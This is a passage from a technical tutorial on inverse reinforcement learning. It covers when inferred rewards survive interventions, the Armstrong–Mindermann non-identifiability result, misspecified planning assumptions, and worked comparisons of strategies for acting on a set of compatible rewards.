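A fee adds the same known amount to both rewards, so their difference doesn't change. Removing an action is also safe, because the difference is still a shaping term for the remaining actions. In both cases, the two rewards also predict the same change in each state's value, because the free number v(s) is the same before and after. But the analyst must know the fee in the reward's units, which requires knowing the temperature in units of money.

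Changing only some of the rewards by a percentage is not safe, because this also changes the part of the reward that the expert's policy does not determine. Changing the discount factor or the transition law is also unsafe, unless the change passes a test like that of Rolland and colleagues.

The effect of a road toll is therefore easier to predict than the effect of a new road layout, at least for one traveller. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, add that when travellers slow each other down, the analyst also needs a model of congestion. They review transport research and find limited evidence on real interventions and on transfer between road networks. They treat accuracy on unseen journeys as evidence only about the population and network that supplied the data.

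### When the expert is not soft-optimal

All these results assume that the expert is soft-optimal and that the observer knows the temperature, the discount factor and the expert's beliefs about the environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop these assumptions. They describe an expert by a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into policies. For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour.

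In the two-state example, one agent receives 2 log 3 in X and tries to maximise its return, while another receives −2 log 3 in X and tries to minimise its return. If both also get the usual entropy bonus, they behave identically in every environment. Observing behaviour in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but it can't show whether an agent is maximising or minimising its return.

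A preference for simplicity cannot be relied on to reject wrong explanations. The second description differs from the first by two minus signs, so it is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They show that several absurd explanations, including a planner that ignores its reward and just carries out the observed policy, have a complexity within a constant of the lowest possible. The constant depends on the programming language, and the theorem does not make the absurd explanations plausible.

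Most observers know something about how an expert plans, but some of their assumptions may be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate study which of these mistakes matter. They count a mistake as harmless if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one for the intended use, such as ranking policies. For soft-optimal experts, a wrong temperature is harmless, but a wrong discount factor or transition law generally is not.

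If the temperature is 1 but the observer assumes 2, every inferred reward doubles. The ranking of policies by return doesn't change, and predictions made at the assumed temperature remain correct, even in new environments. The mistake matters only when the reward's scale is fixed by other information, such as a payoff known in money.

A wrong discount factor can reverse a decision. Suppose a step in X gives a reward of 2.197, each use of x subtracts 1.5, and gamma is 1/2. An observer who sees the expert in both the original and the swapped environment can determine the two amounts separately. But if the observer assumes that gamma is 0.9, they will infer a reward of only 1.221 for a step in X. This inferred reward still fits both policies exactly. In a new problem where using x once immediately earns the reward for X, the inferred reward would lead to a decision against x, although x would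 gain 0.697.

An agent's mistaken beliefs can reverse the sign of the recovered reward. An agent may take action x because it wants to be in state Y and wrongly thinks x leads there. If x actually leads to state X, an observer who assumes the agent knows the true transition law would conclude that it wants to be in X.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is to add normative assumptions about how behaviour relates to what the agent really wants, such as the assumption that people are usually not trying to defeat their own goals. Behaviour cannot confirm such an assumption, but it may still be much more credible than the alternative.

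Another reply is to collect other kinds of data, such as comparisons. Suppose the reward is u for being in X and log 3 − u/2 for taking x. If the expert prefers one step in X to taking x once, u must be above 0.732. If the answers follow a softmax with a known temperature, their frequencies determine u. However, interpreting comparisons requires its own behavioural model. An agent that works against its own reward might also answer every question backwards, so this reply still depends on a normative assumption.

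The observer can also keep every reward that fits the expert's behavior under at least one plausible combination of temperature, discount factor and planner. This avoids a false conclusion about the reward, but the observer must still choose a policy.

### Acting on a set of rewards

Take the swapped two-state environment again, and suppose outside evidence shows that the expert dislikes neither being in X nor taking x. Then u lies between 0, the action reward, and 2 log 3, the state reward. The planner can pick one reward, minimise the worst loss over the set, or average the rewards according to their probabilities:

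| Plan | Probability of x | Loss if the state reward is true | Loss if the action reward is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the state reward | 0.250 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Pick the action reward | 0.750 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Minimise the worst loss | 0.500 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Average, with 90% on the state reward | 0.293 | 0.010 | 0.918 |

**Picking one reward** takes a single run of soft value iteration and causes no loss if the choice is right. It is sensible when a transfer test shows that all the compatible rewards agree in the new environment, or when outside evidence supports the restriction used to select the reward. Otherwise the planner risks the full loss from a wrong choice, often without knowing how large it is.

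Planning for the worst case gives a guarantee, but it sacrifices some performance even when the most likely reward is the true one. The guarantee also requires outside limits on the reward, because if u could be any number, every policy would have an unbounded worst-case loss. Computing the plan can take a long time. The loss is convex in the reward, so it is greatest at a corner of the set of possible rewards, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

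The comparison here should use losses, not returns. Adding 1 to the state reward everywhere changes no agent's behaviour, but a planner who maximises the lower of the two returns would then switch from the even split to the action reward's policy, because the state reward would no longer give the lower return.

Averaging the rewards takes no more computation than picking one. The score is linear in the reward, so the plan with the highest expected score is the soft-optimal policy for the probability-weighted average reward. When the state reward has a 90% probability, averaging has an expected loss of 0.100, compared with 0.110 for picking the state reward and 0.288 for the even split.

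The weakness of averaging is that the 90% comes from the prior. All compatible rewards make the demonstrations equally likely, so the data do not change their relative probabilities. When the prior is little more than a guess, the worst-case plan is easier to defend, provided the planner can justify the limits on the set of rewards.
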